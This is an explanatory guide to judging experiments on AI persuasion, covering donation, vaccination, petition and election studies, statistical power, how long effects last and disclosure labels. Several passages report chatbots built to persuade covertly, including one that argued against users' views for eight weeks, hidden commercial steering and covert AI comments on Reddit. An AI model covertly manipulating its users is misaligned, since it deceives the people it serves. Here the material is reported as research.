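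This approach underestimates the message's effect on those who read it, because it includes people who skipped the message and so couldn't respond to it. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (Nakamura and Imai, 2026) describes a way to estimate the effect on engaged readers without dropping everyone who fails a check. The method needs at least three checks whose errors are unrelated, which short surveys seldom have. In most experiments it is easier to check attention before assignment, when the message can't yet have affected who passes, and then show every participant the whole text.

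### When the AI advises instead of persuading

Maier and colleagues also found no detectable difference in donations in an experiment on sharing a £97 lottery prize with a malaria charity. Of the 572 participants, 423 decided how to share the prize and the rest acted as human advisers.

| Advice before the decision | Average donation (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| From ChatGPT-5.5 | £25.8 (21.9 to 29.7) |
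| From another participant | £28.3 (24.5 to 32.2) |
| None | £30.4 (26.2 to 34.5) |

People rated the AI's advice as far more convincing than the human advice (d = 0.91) and considered the AI more rational and trustworthy. A charity that chose its messages by asking people how convincing they were would have picked the AI's but raised no more money.

This result is better evidence against an increase in donations than it may seem. People who received AI advice gave £4.6 less on average than people who received no advice. The paper's test statistic implies a standard error of about £2.9, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −£10.3 to +£1.1. The AI's advice may have lowered donations by a third or had no effect, but it is unlikely to have raised them by more than about £1.

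Maier and colleagues also report Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. In the comparison of AI advice with no advice, the data were 2.4 times as likely under no difference as under the range of effects they had assumed. They rightly call this weak evidence. In the comparison of AI advice with human advice, the Bayes factor was 5.2 in favor of no difference, which is moderate evidence.

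However, the researchers did not tell the AI to persuade anyone. They described the decision, told it that a user would ask for advice, and asked it to stay on topic. It shared facts about the charity more often than the human advisers did and wrote about eight times as many words, but it mostly went along with what people already wanted. It affirmed their plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers, and never openly challenged them. When the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. But when it named a sum in conversation, it suggested £36.7 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.9.

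The result therefore doesn't contradict the experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, in which a model told to raise money for Save the Children did much better than professional canvassers. The charity, the model and the amounts of money also differed, so the instruction may not be the only reason the results differed. But we can learn little about an AI that argues with people from a null result for one that agrees with them.

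The comparison with no advice has another weakness. Only the people who were going to get advice had to state beforehand how much they planned to give. Someone who has already named a figure may be inclined to stick to it.

Maier and colleagues handled one source of bias well. Only 64% of the people with a human adviser believed they were talking to a human. The researchers kept everyone in the main analysis and used the believers only for a second check, which gave the same result for donations. Reporting results only for the believers could have biased the comparison, because it would have selected people by something that happened after assignment.

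### Small stakes, floors and ceilings

Even a large experiment can be poorly suited to detecting a message's effect. In the climate letters experiment, parents chose whether to give away or keep 50 cents. That was a quarter of what they earned for taking part, but 43% of them had household incomes of $100,000 or more. People may give or keep so little out of habit, without weighing what they have just read. The small sum could also exaggerate a message's effect, since someone who would never give $50 may easily be persuaded to give 50 cents.

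Parents also had to give everything or nothing. If a letter had made a parent willing to give 20 cents instead of 10, the experiment would have recorded no change.

A lottery lets researchers offer a larger sum, but participants may discount money they will probably never win. If the experiment by Maier and colleagues had one prize for the 423 people who made the decision, each choice was worth about 23p on average. Researchers could vary the sum at random between participants to test whether a null result depends on the amount at stake.

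A study may also find no difference because most people would give without the AI message. In one of the studies of social media appeals for cancer charities, 90% of participants gave something, so no message could have raised the share who gave by more than 10 percentage points. When most people give, the amount given is a better measure. The same limit can apply to opinions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI's advantage over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who began with fairly low agreement and 3.7 among those who began with fairly high agreement. They suggest that part of the gap may be due to the second group having less room to increase their agreement.

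Near the floor, few people donate, so a difference between messages is harder to detect. Suppose an AI message brings in 25% more donors than a factual text. Detecting that gain with 80% power takes about 250 people per group if half of people give after the factual text, but about 14,000 per group if 2% do. Giving in the climate letters experiment was close to 50%, so neither a floor nor a ceiling explains its donation result.

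### Many outcomes and missing studies

Researchers who find nothing on their main outcome usually look at others, and with enough of them, something will turn up. The climate researchers compared five emotions for each kind of letter, ten comparisons in all. One was significant: parents felt slightly less relaxed about the future after the child's letters than after the report (p = 0.046). If the letters affected no emotions and the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be:

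1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

The simplest correction multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, so with ten tests, 0.046 becomes 0.46. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues took the number of tests into account when they checked whether any individual human had beaten the AI. Three of their 318 estimates were significantly higher than the AI's, but chance would have produced about 16 if every human had been exactly as good as the AI.

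Such corrections also make real effects harder to detect. This may have happened in Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments, where the chatbot's possible gain in donations was not significant after correction.

Readers who see only published studies may also overestimate the effect, because researchers and journals may not publish null results. Suppose many teams repeat the donation experiment, the true gain is 3 points, and each team's standard error is 2.8. Only teams that happen to estimate more than 5.5 points get a significant positive result. If journals publish only those results, the average published gain will be about 7 points, more than twice the true gain.

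*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* looked for signs of publication bias. When small studies report larger effects than big ones, small studies with disappointing results may be missing. Egger's test, which checks for this pattern, was significant (p = 0.018). A second method, which estimates how many studies are missing, found none. The paper attributes the first result mainly to the small number of studies and the large differences between them, and concludes that the risk of publication bias is low. That is plausible, since a single small study with personalised messages stood out. But with only 12 estimates, the second method's result is weak evidence that no studies are missing.

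The climate letters experiment helps reduce this bias just by being public. Readers can also search preregistration sites for studies that were registered but not published, although a recent study may still be unfinished.

### A checklist for null results

- Compare the top of the confidence interval with the smallest gain worth having. If the top is higher, the study has not ruled out a useful effect.
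- If the study reports no interval for the difference, divide the difference by its t statistic to get the standard error, then go 1.96 standard errors either way.
- If the researchers call two messages equivalent, check which bounds they used and whether they chose them in advance.
- Count the people assigned to each group and the people analysed. Be wary if the shares differ, or if the researchers excluded people for something they did after assignment.
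- Read the instructions to the model. An AI that nobody told to persuade can't show how well AI persuades.
- Look at how many people acted in the comparison group, how much money was at stake and whether they could give part of it.
- Check the preregistration for the main outcome and for any planned outcomes missing from the paper.

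## Checking whether the effect lasts

Most of the experiments described so far measured what people thought or did within minutes of a message. How much this short window matters depends on the action. A petition signature counts even if the signer soon forgets it, and a charity can spend a donation even if the donor later changes their mind. A follow-up can still be useful, because someone who gives today may turn down another charity's appeal next month, in which case the message only redirected money.

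Vaccination is harder, because a parent's intention has to last until the child is at the clinic. It may have to last until a second visit, since most children who start before age 15 need two doses, according to the CDC page in the HPV trial.

For a habit, such as eating less meat, the effect has to survive every meal. Suppose a message gets someone to skip four meat dishes in the first month, and half of the remaining effect disappears each month. The total is:

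4 + 2 + 1 + … = 4 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 8 dishes

If the effect never faded, the total would be 48 in the first year alone. These cases would look almost the same in an experiment that stopped after a week. It is easier to check whether the effect lasts for monthly giving than for diet, because a donor who signs up once keeps paying until they cancel.

### How researchers measure persistence

Researchers contact the participants again after some days or weeks and repeat the original questions. They then calculate how much of the first effect is left:

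share remaining = later difference between the groups ÷ immediate difference between the groups

Both differences need a comparison group, since opinions can drift for reasons unrelated to the message. They should also be measured in the same people. Otherwise the effect may seem to fade or last only because different people answered the second survey.

An effect may shrink over time because people forget what they read, or because part of the first effect was politeness. If it was politeness, the later figure is the better estimate of how much the message changed their minds.

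Dropout is a bigger problem in follow-ups than in a single session, because parents annoyed by a chatbot can ignore the next invitation. In the HPV trial, 73% of the 1,297 parents reported their intentions at 15 days and 69% at 45 days. The response rates at 45 days were 71% for parents who received no message, 70% for the official material, 64% for the default chatbot and 71% for the conversational one.

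Sehgal and colleagues again estimated the missing answers statistically, which works if parents who left would have answered like similar parents who stayed. But 36% of the default group was missing. If those parents were 5 points less willing than estimated, the group's average would be 1.8 points too high (0.36 × 5), about half the effect the trial found for this chatbot at 45 days. The comparison with the official material is less sensitive to this error. If the estimates for missing parents were 5 points too high in both groups, the difference between the groups would change by only 0.3 points.

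### Vaccination intentions after 15 and 45 days

The HPV trial is the best available test of whether an AI message has a more lasting effect than a factual text. The table gives each group's gain over no message, in points out of 100, with 95% intervals for the follow-ups.

| | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days | Share remaining at 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official material | 13.5 | 6.1 (2.4 to 9.8) | 5.9 (2.1 to 9.7) | 44% |
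| Default chatbot | 12.1 | 3.3 (−0.4 to 6.9) | 3.7 (−0.1 to 7.5) | 31% |
| Conversational chatbot | 8.4 | 3.8 (0.3 to 7.3) | 3.0 (−0.7 to 6.6) | 35% |

At 15 days, the official material and the conversational chatbot still had a statistically significant effect, but the default chatbot did not. At 45 days, only the official material's effect was still significant. The journal version of the trial, *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2026), reports that neither chatbot raised intentions at 45 days, while the official material "maintained modest effects".

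There is only weak evidence that the official page had a lasting effect and the chatbots did not. At 45 days, the default chatbot's effect narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053). It was 2.2 points behind the official page, with an interval from −6.1 to 1.8, and the conversational chatbot was 2.9 points behind (−6.8 to 0.9). Chance could explain either gap, but the intervals make it unlikely that either chatbot had a lasting advantage over the page of more than about 2 points.

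The effects faded unevenly. The official material lost more than half of its effect in the first 15 days and almost nothing in the next 30. So the constant halving in the meat example is a simplification, and a single follow-up can't show whether an effect is still shrinking or has leveled off.

In these figures, parents who reported at a follow-up that their child had had the vaccine received an intention score of 100. When Sehgal and colleagues left those parents out, the gains at 45 days fell to 4.1 points for the official material, 1.5 for the default chatbot and 2.3 for the conversational one. The original scoring is more informative, because the second analysis excludes people for something they did after assignment and leaves out exactly those who acted.

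### How many vaccinations could the trial have detected?

No group reported significantly more vaccinations than the parents who got no message. By day 45, 82 parents, about 9% of those who answered, said their child had received at least one dose. The odds ratios in the paper imply rates of roughly 7% with no message, 11% with the official material, 11% or 12% with the default chatbot and 8% with the conversational one.

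| Vaccinated by day 45 | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Official material compared with no message | 1.57 (0.82 to 3.03) |
| Default chatbot compared with no message | 1.72 (0.89 to 3.31) |
| Conversational chatbot compared with no message | 1.14 (0.56 to 2.29) |
| Default chatbot compared with official material | 1.09 (0.62 to 1.92) |
| Conversational chatbot compared with official material | 0.72 (0.39 to 1.33) |

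With about 220 answers per group and a rate of 7% without a message, the smallest increase that the trial had an 80% chance of detecting was about 8 percentage points:

2.8 × √(0.07 × 0.93 ÷ 220 + 0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 220) = 0.083

For the trial to detect an effect, a message would have had to raise the vaccination rate from 7% to 15% within six weeks. The parents' own answers suggest a much smaller effect. Taken literally, a gain of 5.9 points in the chance of vaccinating within a year means about six extra vaccinations per 100 children over the year, and fewer by day 45. So even if every parent had done what they said, the trial would probably have missed the effect. Sehgal and colleagues acknowledge that they recruited fewer than the 431 people per group they had planned, and that 45 days may be too short.

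The count of vaccinations is also doubtful. By day 15, 63 of the 952 parents who answered (6.6%) reported one. That is more than parents' own estimates before the trial would suggest, since they had put the chance of vaccination at 27 in 100 over a year, or about 1 in 100 over 15 days. At the start, 12% had been unsure whether their child had already had the vaccine, and some of them may have later checked the records and found an earlier dose. More of these unsure parents were in the default chatbot group (47) than in the group with no message (35), which could account for some of the default chatbot's apparent lead.

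The trial did let parents give part of their pay to an immunisation charity, a costly act that they didn't have to remember to do later. The default chatbot and the official material had almost the same effect on giving (odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.65 to 1.63), though the interval is wide enough to include a useful difference in either direction.

### Opinions a month after a conversation

Researchers have tracked opinions over time more successfully than behaviour. In their British experiments on political issues, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recontacted participants after one month, including some who had read a static AI-written message. Chen and colleagues recontacted 3,412 Americans after five weeks, some of whom had discussed immigration with a chatbot and others of whom had watched a video of a human advocate.

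| | Immediate effect | Later effect (95% interval) | Share remaining (rough 95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o | 8.8 points | 3.2 (2.1 to 4.2) | 36% (24 to 48%) |
| Second conversation, on another issue | 9.0 points | 3.8 (2.9 to 4.6) | 42% (32 to 52%) |
| Static message by GPT-4o | 6.1 points | 3.0 (1.5 to 4.5) | 50% (23 to 76%) |
| Video of a human advocate | 0.35 scale points | 0.20 (0.12 to 0.27) | 56% (33 to 80%) |

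(The ranges in the last column are approximate calculations from the standard errors. The video study used a different scale, so only its share is comparable.)

After a month, the conversation's advantage over the static message had fallen from 2.9 points to about 0.1. The interval for that drop is 0.5 to 5.2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. A rough interval for the remaining advantage is −1.7 to 1.9 points, so a small lasting effect is still possible.

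Chen and colleagues found no detectable difference between chatbot and video at either time. Together with the HPV trial, that makes three studies that followed both a conversation and a fixed message for at least a month, and none found the conversation detectably more effective at the end. The fixed messages were quite different, though, since the HPV material was official information and the other two argued openly for one side.

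It isn't clear why a conversation loses its lead. People may forget most of the extra facts a chatbot gives them. Or part of the early lead may have come from politeness toward a chatbot that had just spent nine minutes discussing their views.

Shifts in election preferences also faded. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had models argue for one of the two main candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, Harris voters moved almost 4 points out of 100 towards Trump after talking to a pro-Trump model, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris after talking to a pro-Harris one, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Roughly a third of the effect remained a month later, according to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*,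 which is about one point if the original shift was 2 or 3. The American experiment compared conversations for one candidate with conversations for the other, so it can't show whether a leaflet's effect would have lasted as well.

An older study reported a much more durable effect. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo answered people's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. Costello and colleagues corrected the data in September 2026, and both findings stand. The follow-ups, at 10 days and two months, cover only the first of the two experiments, which has 748 participants in the corrected data. The comparison group chatted about something unrelated, so this study doesn't compare AI dialogue with a static message either.

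The difference may be due to the topic. Voters hear about the candidates every day, and each new story can push them back towards their old view. Few people come across new arguments about a decades-old conspiracy theory, so a change in that belief may last. If this is right, a change in a parent's view of a vaccine probably lasts for a length of time between the two, depending on how often friends or the news bring the vaccine up.

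### What a trial of lasting behaviour would need

All of those follow-ups measured opinions. The petition and donation experiments counted real acts, but only during the session. Hou and colleagues counted vaccinations and bookings in China while parents still had the chatbot and the reminders. Their figures don't show how many parents kept their appointments. Of these studies, only the HPV trial compared the effects of an AI message and a factual text on behaviour weeks later, and it was too small to show whether those effects differed.

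A better trial would count vaccinations from official records. Parents would give permission before the computer assigned them to a group, so that the message couldn't affect who agreed. The researchers could then count nearly everyone, including parents who stopped answering emails, which would mostly remove the problem of uneven dropout. Records would also show whether a child had already had a dose and whether a second one followed. The same method would work for voting, since American states record who voted (though not for whom). Lin and colleagues found that a model arguing for people's preferred candidate raised their stated likelihood of voting by about 2 points, and state records could show whether turnout also rose.

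The trial could add a group that reads a static AI-written message, alongside the groups that get the AI conversation, the official page or no message. This would show whether the conversation works better than a static message by enough to justify the extra effort. The main count should come after 12 months, because the intention question covers that period.

Such a study would also have to be large. Detecting a rise from 7% to 10% with 80% power takes about 1,350 people per group. If the rate is 10% with the official page, detecting a rise to 12% with a chatbot takes about 3,800 per group.

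Surveys could still show when intentions fade, and people do answer them after a long gap. In *Examining Long-Term Effects of Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Recommendation Messages*, a Japanese study of statistical and narrative messages, 978 of 1,432 mothers (68%) responded after four months, about the same share as in the HPV trial after 45 days. But each survey also reminds parents about the vaccine, including those who got no message, and this could hide a difference between the groups. Researchers could avoid most of this reminder effect by surveying only a random part of each group, at randomly chosen times, and contacting no one else before the final count.

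A charity could run a similar trial more cheaply because it already records donors' payments. It would randomly assign people to receive an AI message or a factual page, each with the same invitation to give monthly, and compare the average amount paid per person in each group after a year. The average should include everyone contacted, even people who never signed up or soon cancelled.

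## Carrying a survey result over to ordinary life

Most researchers who have reported large effects of AI messages paid people to read or chat, so their results apply to people who had already agreed to listen. A charity that emails 100,000 people can't make any of them open the message, so it also has to account for the people who never read it.

### What a paid survey supplies

Paying survey participants secures their attention. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research on AI persuasion measures changes of opinion under "enforced exposure" and does not consider whether people see such outreach as legitimate. Guaranteed attention exaggerates the effect of both leaflets and chatbots, without necessarily favouring either.

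Almost everyone who started a chat in the petition experiments finished it. A guaranteed conversation helps only the chatbot, because people can read a leaflet's main point in its first sentence, even if they then throw it away. A chatbot that opens with a question has almost no effect if the person doesn't reply.

Many participants also don't know who is talking to them or that the aim is to persuade them. A charity that wants to keep its donors' trust can hardly hide either fact. Disclosing the purpose of a factual text doesn't make it less effective.

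The survey then shows participants a button and, in the donation experiments, gives them the money to donate. A charity can put a button in its own chat, so the button carries over fairly well, although giving away a bonus received minutes ago is easier than finding a bank card. Timing seems to matter. About four and a half months after the Save the Children conversations, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave the participants a new donation decision. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on it, and the difference between them was 1.4 percentage points of the bonus (95% interval −2.2 to 5.0).

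### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued covertly

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, removed two of these advantages, the guaranteed conversation about the issue and the button. In their preregistered field experiment, a computer assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups, and the researchers measured their opinions on an economic policy.

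| What participants got | Effect on opinion | Equivalent on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary chatbot | – | – |
| A chatbot that covertly argued against their view whenever the policy came up, for eight weeks | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 pp |
| An ordinary chatbot, then one openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 pp |

A single open conversation had more than ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument. Chance can't explain a gap that large. If the three groups were the same size, a rough 95% interval for the covert effect runs from −0.05 to 0.12, and even the top of that range is a third of the open conversation's effect. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would narrow the interval.

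The covert effect is an average over people who discussed the policy often, rarely or never, because the chatbot waited for the topic to arise naturally. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets may go eight weeks without mentioning economic policy. The average therefore depends on two quantities:

average effect = share of people who heard the arguments × effect on those people

Suppose the covert arguments were as persuasive as the open conversation. The experiment would then have produced an average of 0.034 if the policy had come up with about one person in eleven:

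0.034 ÷ 0.36 = 9%

If the issue came up with everyone, the covert arguments had almost no effect. Velez and colleagues emphasize exposure, concluding that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Which explanation is right matters to a campaign, because better arguments would help if people were hearing weak ones but not if they weren't hearing any.

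Timing may also explain part of the gap. If around 40% of the open conversation's effect remained after a month, as in the British experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 0.36 would become about 0.14. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, the effect of an AI conversation on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points. The same proportional loss would reduce 0.36 to about 0.05, not far above the covert chatbot's effect. So one open conversation has a much larger effect than the covert chatbot on the day, but the difference may be small a few months later.

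The covert group faced an unusually demanding comparison, because the ordinary group's chatbot presumably also answered when someone asked about the policy. The tiny gain of 0.034 is therefore closer to what advocacy adds over an ordinary informative answer than to what it adds over no answer. This is nearly the comparison between an AI message and a factual text.

The experiment measured opinion, not action. The covert chatbot also argued against whatever each person already thought, so it never tried to rouse people who agreed with it. In the petition experiments, mainly existing supporters became more likely to sign. The chatbot trial didn't test whether a charity's chatbot could encourage sympathetic people to give.

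Covert influence may also work better when people have asked the model to help them choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied 2,012 people who used either a search engine or a chatbot to pick an e-book to receive. The participants didn't know about the commercial influence built into the experiment. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a feature in *Science*, mentions an experiment in which an AI quietly recommended one of two books and 68% of people took that one. If the books were equally appealing, about half would have taken it anyway. However, the books were free, and few people have firm views on which of two books to read.

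### A weaker text can do more if more people read it

If a vaccine page and a chatbot have similar effects on each person, the one that reaches more people could have the larger total effect. Reach can also outweigh a very large difference in effect, as in the example below. The 12.8 points come from the first petition study, and the other numbers are invented.

| | AI conversation | Short text |
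|---|---|---|
| Effect on someone who chats or reads | 12.8 pp | 1 pp |
| Share of the audience who do so | 2% | 40% |
| Effect on the whole audience | 0.26 pp | 0.40 pp |
| Extra signatures per 100,000 people | 256 | 400 |

The text brings in more signatures even though the conversation is almost 13 times as effective per person. The conversation would bring in as many if 3.1% of the audience accepted it (0.4 ÷ 12.8).

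The few real figures for acceptance rates are no higher than 2%. According to Huxiu, researchers at Yale ran Facebook advertisements that offered $1 for chatting with an AI about politics. The advertisements reached 8,000 people, and 73 of them (0.9%) stayed for at least two rounds. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that one American campaign used chatbots to text voters in 2026, and 1.7% of them replied. The supplier that Javaid describes held fewer than one conversation for every 100 texts it sent, although some voters probably got several texts. The effect of the conversation in the example would be 0.22 points at the campaign's rate of 1.7% and 0.12 points at the Yale rate of 0.9%.

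Tappin's *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that the number of people who see a message usually matters more to its total effect than how persuasive it is. Some digital content reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while even a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times as persuasive as an average one. DC Weekly, the Russian-linked website, fits this pattern, because AI let it publish more articles rather than more persuasive ones.

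The argument is weaker when both messages reach people in the same way. If a charity emails an AI-written appeal to half of its list and a fact sheet to the other half, under the same subject line, about as many people will open one as the other, so the more persuasive one will do better. Reach matters most when the format changes how many people take part, as it does with a conversation.

Nor does a charity have to choose. It can print the text and put a link to the chatbot underneath. If the 2% who accept the chat would otherwise have read the text, the total is:

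0.40 + 0.02 × (12.8 − 1) = 0.64 pp

People who accept an invitation to chat may also respond differently from people researchers paid to chat. Those who volunteer to talk about factory farming probably care about it already, so their opinions have less room to change, but they may be more willing to sign.

### Telling people that AI wrote the message

Whether disclosing the use of AI reduces a message's effect seems to depend on the outcome. There is some evidence that it does for donations. The fundraising letters that Niu and colleagues tested no longer increased donations once the letters disclosed the use of AI, even when a person had written the letter and AI had only edited it.

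That result comes from a single experiment, and disclosure may have reduced the gain without eliminating it. Still, participants in the donation experiments weren't told who wrote the messages, so a charity that used the same methods but labeled its messages as AI-written might raise less.

In *Mind the Gap! Choice Independence in Using Multilingual LLMs*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025) studied readers' own beliefs about who wrote a text, rather than the effect of a label. Participants read an advertisement for the wildlife charity WWF in English or Spanish, then divided £1.50 between themselves and the charity. They couldn't reliably tell whether a person or a model had written the advertisement. Among Spanish-speaking women, those who believed AI had written it gave substantially less and were much more likely to give nothing. The other groups showed differences in the same direction,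 but these were small and not statistically significant.

The researchers didn't randomise those beliefs, so this is weaker evidence than a test of labels. Someone who finds an advertisement cold or clumsy may give less for that reason and also guess that a machine wrote it. The pattern is also clear in only one of several subgroups, so it may be due to chance.

In the same experiment, some participants read WWF's own mission statement instead of an advertisement, which allows a more direct comparison between an appeal and information. Donations varied very little across all the texts, apart from moderate evidence that advertisements people wrote without AI raised less. The mission statement describes the charity's work without the effort at persuasion that the advertisement writers had an incentive to make, and it seems to have done about as well. It isn't neutral, though, because a charity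 writes its mission statement to present itself well.

Labels have had less effect on opinions. In the experiment on policy messages by Gallegos and colleagues, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument on one of four subjects, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. A computer assigned each participant's text a label naming an AI author, a label naming a human author, or no label. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* that support moved by 9.74 percentage points on average, whatever the label, and that 92% of participants said they believed the label they saw. Older participants reacted somewhat worse to the AI label than to the human one.

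The label's wording may have helped, since it described the author as "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", which is closer to a recommendation than a warning. The researchers also chose topics on which people don't hold strong party views, and the texts were factual and logical in tone. A less flattering label on an emotional appeal might have given a different result.

People's reactions to an AI author may also offset each other, since some distrust it while others let their guard down. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) describes experiments in which a model argued with participants about topics such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, and were persuaded more, than those who thought they were talking to a person. Tomaino attributes this to people seeing little point in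 trying to change a machine's mind. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that people were also more open to the opposing political side when they believed its message came from AI.

### Why donors might react differently

A reader can judge an argument about drug imports on its merits, whoever wrote it, but someone reading a fundraising letter also has to trust the sender. If a model wrote the description of a hungry family, the donor may wonder whether the family exists, or whether the charity cares enough to write its own letters.

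Giving also costs money, while changing a rating is free. People who would prefer to keep their £1 can use a line about AI at the foot of the letter as an excuse not to give. If this explanation is right, a label should also reduce the number of people who sign a petition under their real name, though perhaps by less, but nobody in the petition experiments saw such a label.

These explanations are guesses, because the donation and opinion studies used different texts, labels and participants. A direct test would show everyone the same appeal for mosquito nets, randomise the label, and then ask participants for their opinion on foreign aid and for a donation from their bonus. If the label lowered donations but not support for foreign aid, the difference in what the studies measured would explain their different results.

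Disclosing the purpose of a message seems to matter more than disclosing its author. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested both kinds of notice on 60 British policy issues, all of which the researchers had chosen because AI had been persuasive on them before. The AI label had only a small effect. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its influence on every issue, by an estimated 2 points or more. (The method pulls the estimate for each issue towards the average of all 60, so agreement among them is less surprising than it looks.)

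A loss of 2 points is considerable. In the earlier British experiments, conversations were only about 3 to 4 points more persuasive than a static message, so an honest statement of purpose could remove much of that advantage. Accusations from outside may have a similar effect. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. The model was less persuasive when participants had first read that it was biased against their party. In ordinary politics, opponents would make that accusation themselves.

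Fear of being found out can't explain the result for donations, since anyone who opens a fundraising letter knows what it is for. The label must affect donations in some other way, such as by changing how much people trust the charity.

### The missing effects in elections

Tadepalli argues that AI's persuasiveness in the laboratory has not carried over to ordinary life, because there is no sign that it is moving elections. In the American midterm elections of 2026, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending and lost badly. They also didn't do better than their final polling, as one would expect if late advertising had changed minds. The polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

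Tadepalli also cites the record of foreign influence operations. OpenAI's first report on them described five that had used its models, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that the experimental effects are real but argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once the cost of reaching people is included, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. A saving of 25% to 52% would be useful to campaigns, but it wouldn't transform elections.

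The midterm figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Without AI, the campaigns would probably have paid people to make similar advertisements. Human and AI authors are about equally persuasive in writing, so there was little reason to expect that replacing one with the other would swing votes. Nobody randomised the advertisements either, so there is no way to observe how the Republicans would have done without them.

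Chatbots that text voters are closer to what the experiments tested, and here the low take-up explains most of the silence. Suppose that everyone who replied to a campaign's chatbot moved by 21 points, as people did after the open conversation in the eight-week trial. With a reply rate of 1.7%, the effect on all the voters it texted would be:

0.017 × 21 = 0.36 pp

No one could detect a shift of that size in an election where the polls were wrong by four points, so the lack of a detectable swing is compatible with either large effects on the people who reply or none. We also can't tell whether a 1.7% reply rate is poor without knowing how many people would have replied to a text from a volunteer or a link to a page of facts. Between a tenth and a fifth of the voters who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is longer than people spend on most leaflets.

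Campaigns don't always use AI chatbots to change votes. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, told CBS News (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*) that the chatbots were another way to make voters "feel seen and listened to". Other campaigns use them to record what voters care about.

There is better reason to expect AI-generated messages to mobilise supporters outside the laboratory than to change minds, because supporters may need only an occasion to act. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will mostly reinforce existing patterns of behaviour, because most people will continue to read little political news and it is hard to change many people's opinions for long. That prediction is more discouraging for a campaign that needs converts than for a charity with a long list of past donors, though an ordinary reminder might bring in as many of those donors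 as an AI-generated message would.

### Why there are so few field trials

Measuring persuasion in ordinary life is difficult partly because people have to be unaware of it. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran a covert experiment with AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The forum's moderators objected that nobody had authorised it. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) later analysed the AI agents' persuasive tactics, but describes the experiment as discontinued. Velez and colleagues avoided the problem of covert research by giving people a chatbot to use, so participants knew they were in a study but didn't know its purpose.

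A voter guide is easier to defend because nothing has to be hidden. In the weeks around the November 2024 election, *BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, randomly assigned voters to use either a traditional digital guide or a chatbot that answered questions about California's ballot measures from the state's official guide. People with the chatbot did better on in-depth questions about the measures. This well-matched comparison of conversation with fixed information, made during a real campaign, suggests that conversation can help people understand the same facts. But the chatbot's task was to inform, and people who know more about a measure don't necessarily turn out to vote on it.

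No field trial from 2026 seems to have compared an AI message with a factual text and measured what people did outside a survey. The best field evidence on behaviour still comes from the 2024 Chinese vaccine trial, whose comparison group received neither a factual text nor reminders.

Low take-up makes such trials expensive as well as awkward. Suppose that 2% of a charity's mailing list would sign a petition without any message, and that the chatbot and the text have the effects in the invented example. These are the numbers of people needed in each group for 80% power:

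| Comparison | Difference | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation to the chatbot, compared with no message | 0.26 pp | about 50,000 |
| Short text, compared with the invitation to the chatbot | 0.14 pp | about 170,000 |

No university could pay that many people to take a survey. A campaign or a large charity wouldn't have to, because it already has a contact list and sends the messages anyway. The supplier that Javaid describes could have run the second comparison on a small part of its list by randomly assigning voters to receive either the chatbot or a page of facts.
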